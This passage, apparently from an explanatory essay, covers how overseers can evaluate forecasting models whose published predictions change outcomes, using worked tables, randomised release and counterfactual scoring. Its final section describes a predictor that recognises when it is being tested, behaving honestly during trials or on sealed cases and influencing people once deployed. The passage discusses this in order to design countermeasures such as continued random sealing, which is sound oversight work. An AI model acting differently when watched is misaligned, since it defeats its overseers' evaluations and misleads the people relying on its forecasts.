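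| | Incumbent says 0.9 | Candidate says 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning once the forecast is public | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Expected loss when public | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Chance of winning if the forecast is sealed | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected loss when sealed | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The incumbent scores better on the sealed test, but the candidate is a much better predictor for a newspaper that plans to print the forecast. Nearly all of the candidate's public lead of 0.21 comes from lower divergence, and only 0.0075 from lower outcome uncertainty.

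This objection is correct, and it means that overseers should not write off the whole 0.035 in the shop example. They can recover part of it by measuring f(p) − p, the difference between the true probability after a public forecast and the forecast itself. The average of its square is the divergence. Suppose they find the following, after correcting for leaks and the faulty record:

| | Divergence | Outcome uncertainty | Loss |
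|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| Candidate, sealed | 0.012 | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| Candidate, released | 0.006 | 0.151 | 0.157 |

Of the 0.035, 0.029 comes from more predictable shops and 0.006 from forecasts that fit the outcomes better once they are public. The gain in accuracy in public use is therefore 0.014 instead of 0.008.

Overseers cannot estimate f(p), the probability of success after a public forecast of p, from ordinary records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains that most models always give the same forecast to the same kind of case. If shops near a station always get a forecast of 0.8 and usually succeed, the data cannot show whether the station or the forecast is responsible. Overseers can separate the two effects by making small random changes to the published forecast and recording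 which number people saw. Suppose shops of one type succeed 68 per cent of the time after a public forecast of 0.6 and 72 per cent of the time after 0.8. A straight line between these points gives a probability of 0.71 after a forecast of 0.75, so f(p) − p is about −0.04. The estimate is reliable only within the range of forecasts that the overseers tried.

A candidate's error can be smaller when its forecasts are public even if it doesn't understand their effects. If a shop's chance is 0.70 and a public forecast of 0.80 raises it to 0.72, the error falls from 0.10 to 0.08 even if the candidate did not know that anyone would read the forecast. To test for understanding, the overseers could ask the candidate what each shop's chance would be if head office saw 0.6 and if it saw 0.8. They would then pick one of the two numbers at random to show head office, and score only the answer for that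 number. The candidate could improve its score by predicting how head office responds, but not by choosing which number head office sees.

This test needs a lot of data when the response is weak. A candidate that correctly answers 0.68 and 0.72 has an expected lead of only 0.0004 over one that answers 0.70 both times, and that lead takes about 8,400 forecasts to reach two standard errors. The response in the bank-run example is strong enough that about 20 banks might suffice, but the newspaper would have to print alarming forecasts at random and so cause some of the runs. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a milder example, in which a lender would have to assign interest rates at random to learn how they affect repayment. Where random release is unacceptable, they suggest comparing cases just above and just below a threshold, though this measures the effect only near the threshold without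 further assumptions.

### A predictor that recognises the test

Some of these tests fail if the predictor can detect that it is being tested. For example, it may recognise a replay from its dates and recall the outcomes instead of forecasting them. Fresh questions and independent records are the least vulnerable, because detecting the test does not reveal the answers or give access to the record.

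A silent trial, in which nobody reads the forecasts, is weak evidence about a predictor that can detect this. It could forecast honestly during the trial and start influencing people once it was licensed. Tests that move the predictor to new conditions or measure its value to a user have the same weakness if the predictor can tell when the trial ends.

Sealing works better, but only if the candidate cannot tell in advance which forecasts the overseers will seal. Otherwise it could be honest about the sealed shops, and their score would not be evidence about the forecasts that head office sees. If it knows that sealing will stop after three months, it could also avoid influencing anyone until then, and the gap between the two halves would be close to zero. The overseers can prevent this by continuing to seal a small random share of forecasts after they install the candidate. If the chain has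 1,000 shops and the overseers seal 5 per cent of the forecasts each week, they will have 350 sealed outcomes every seven weeks.
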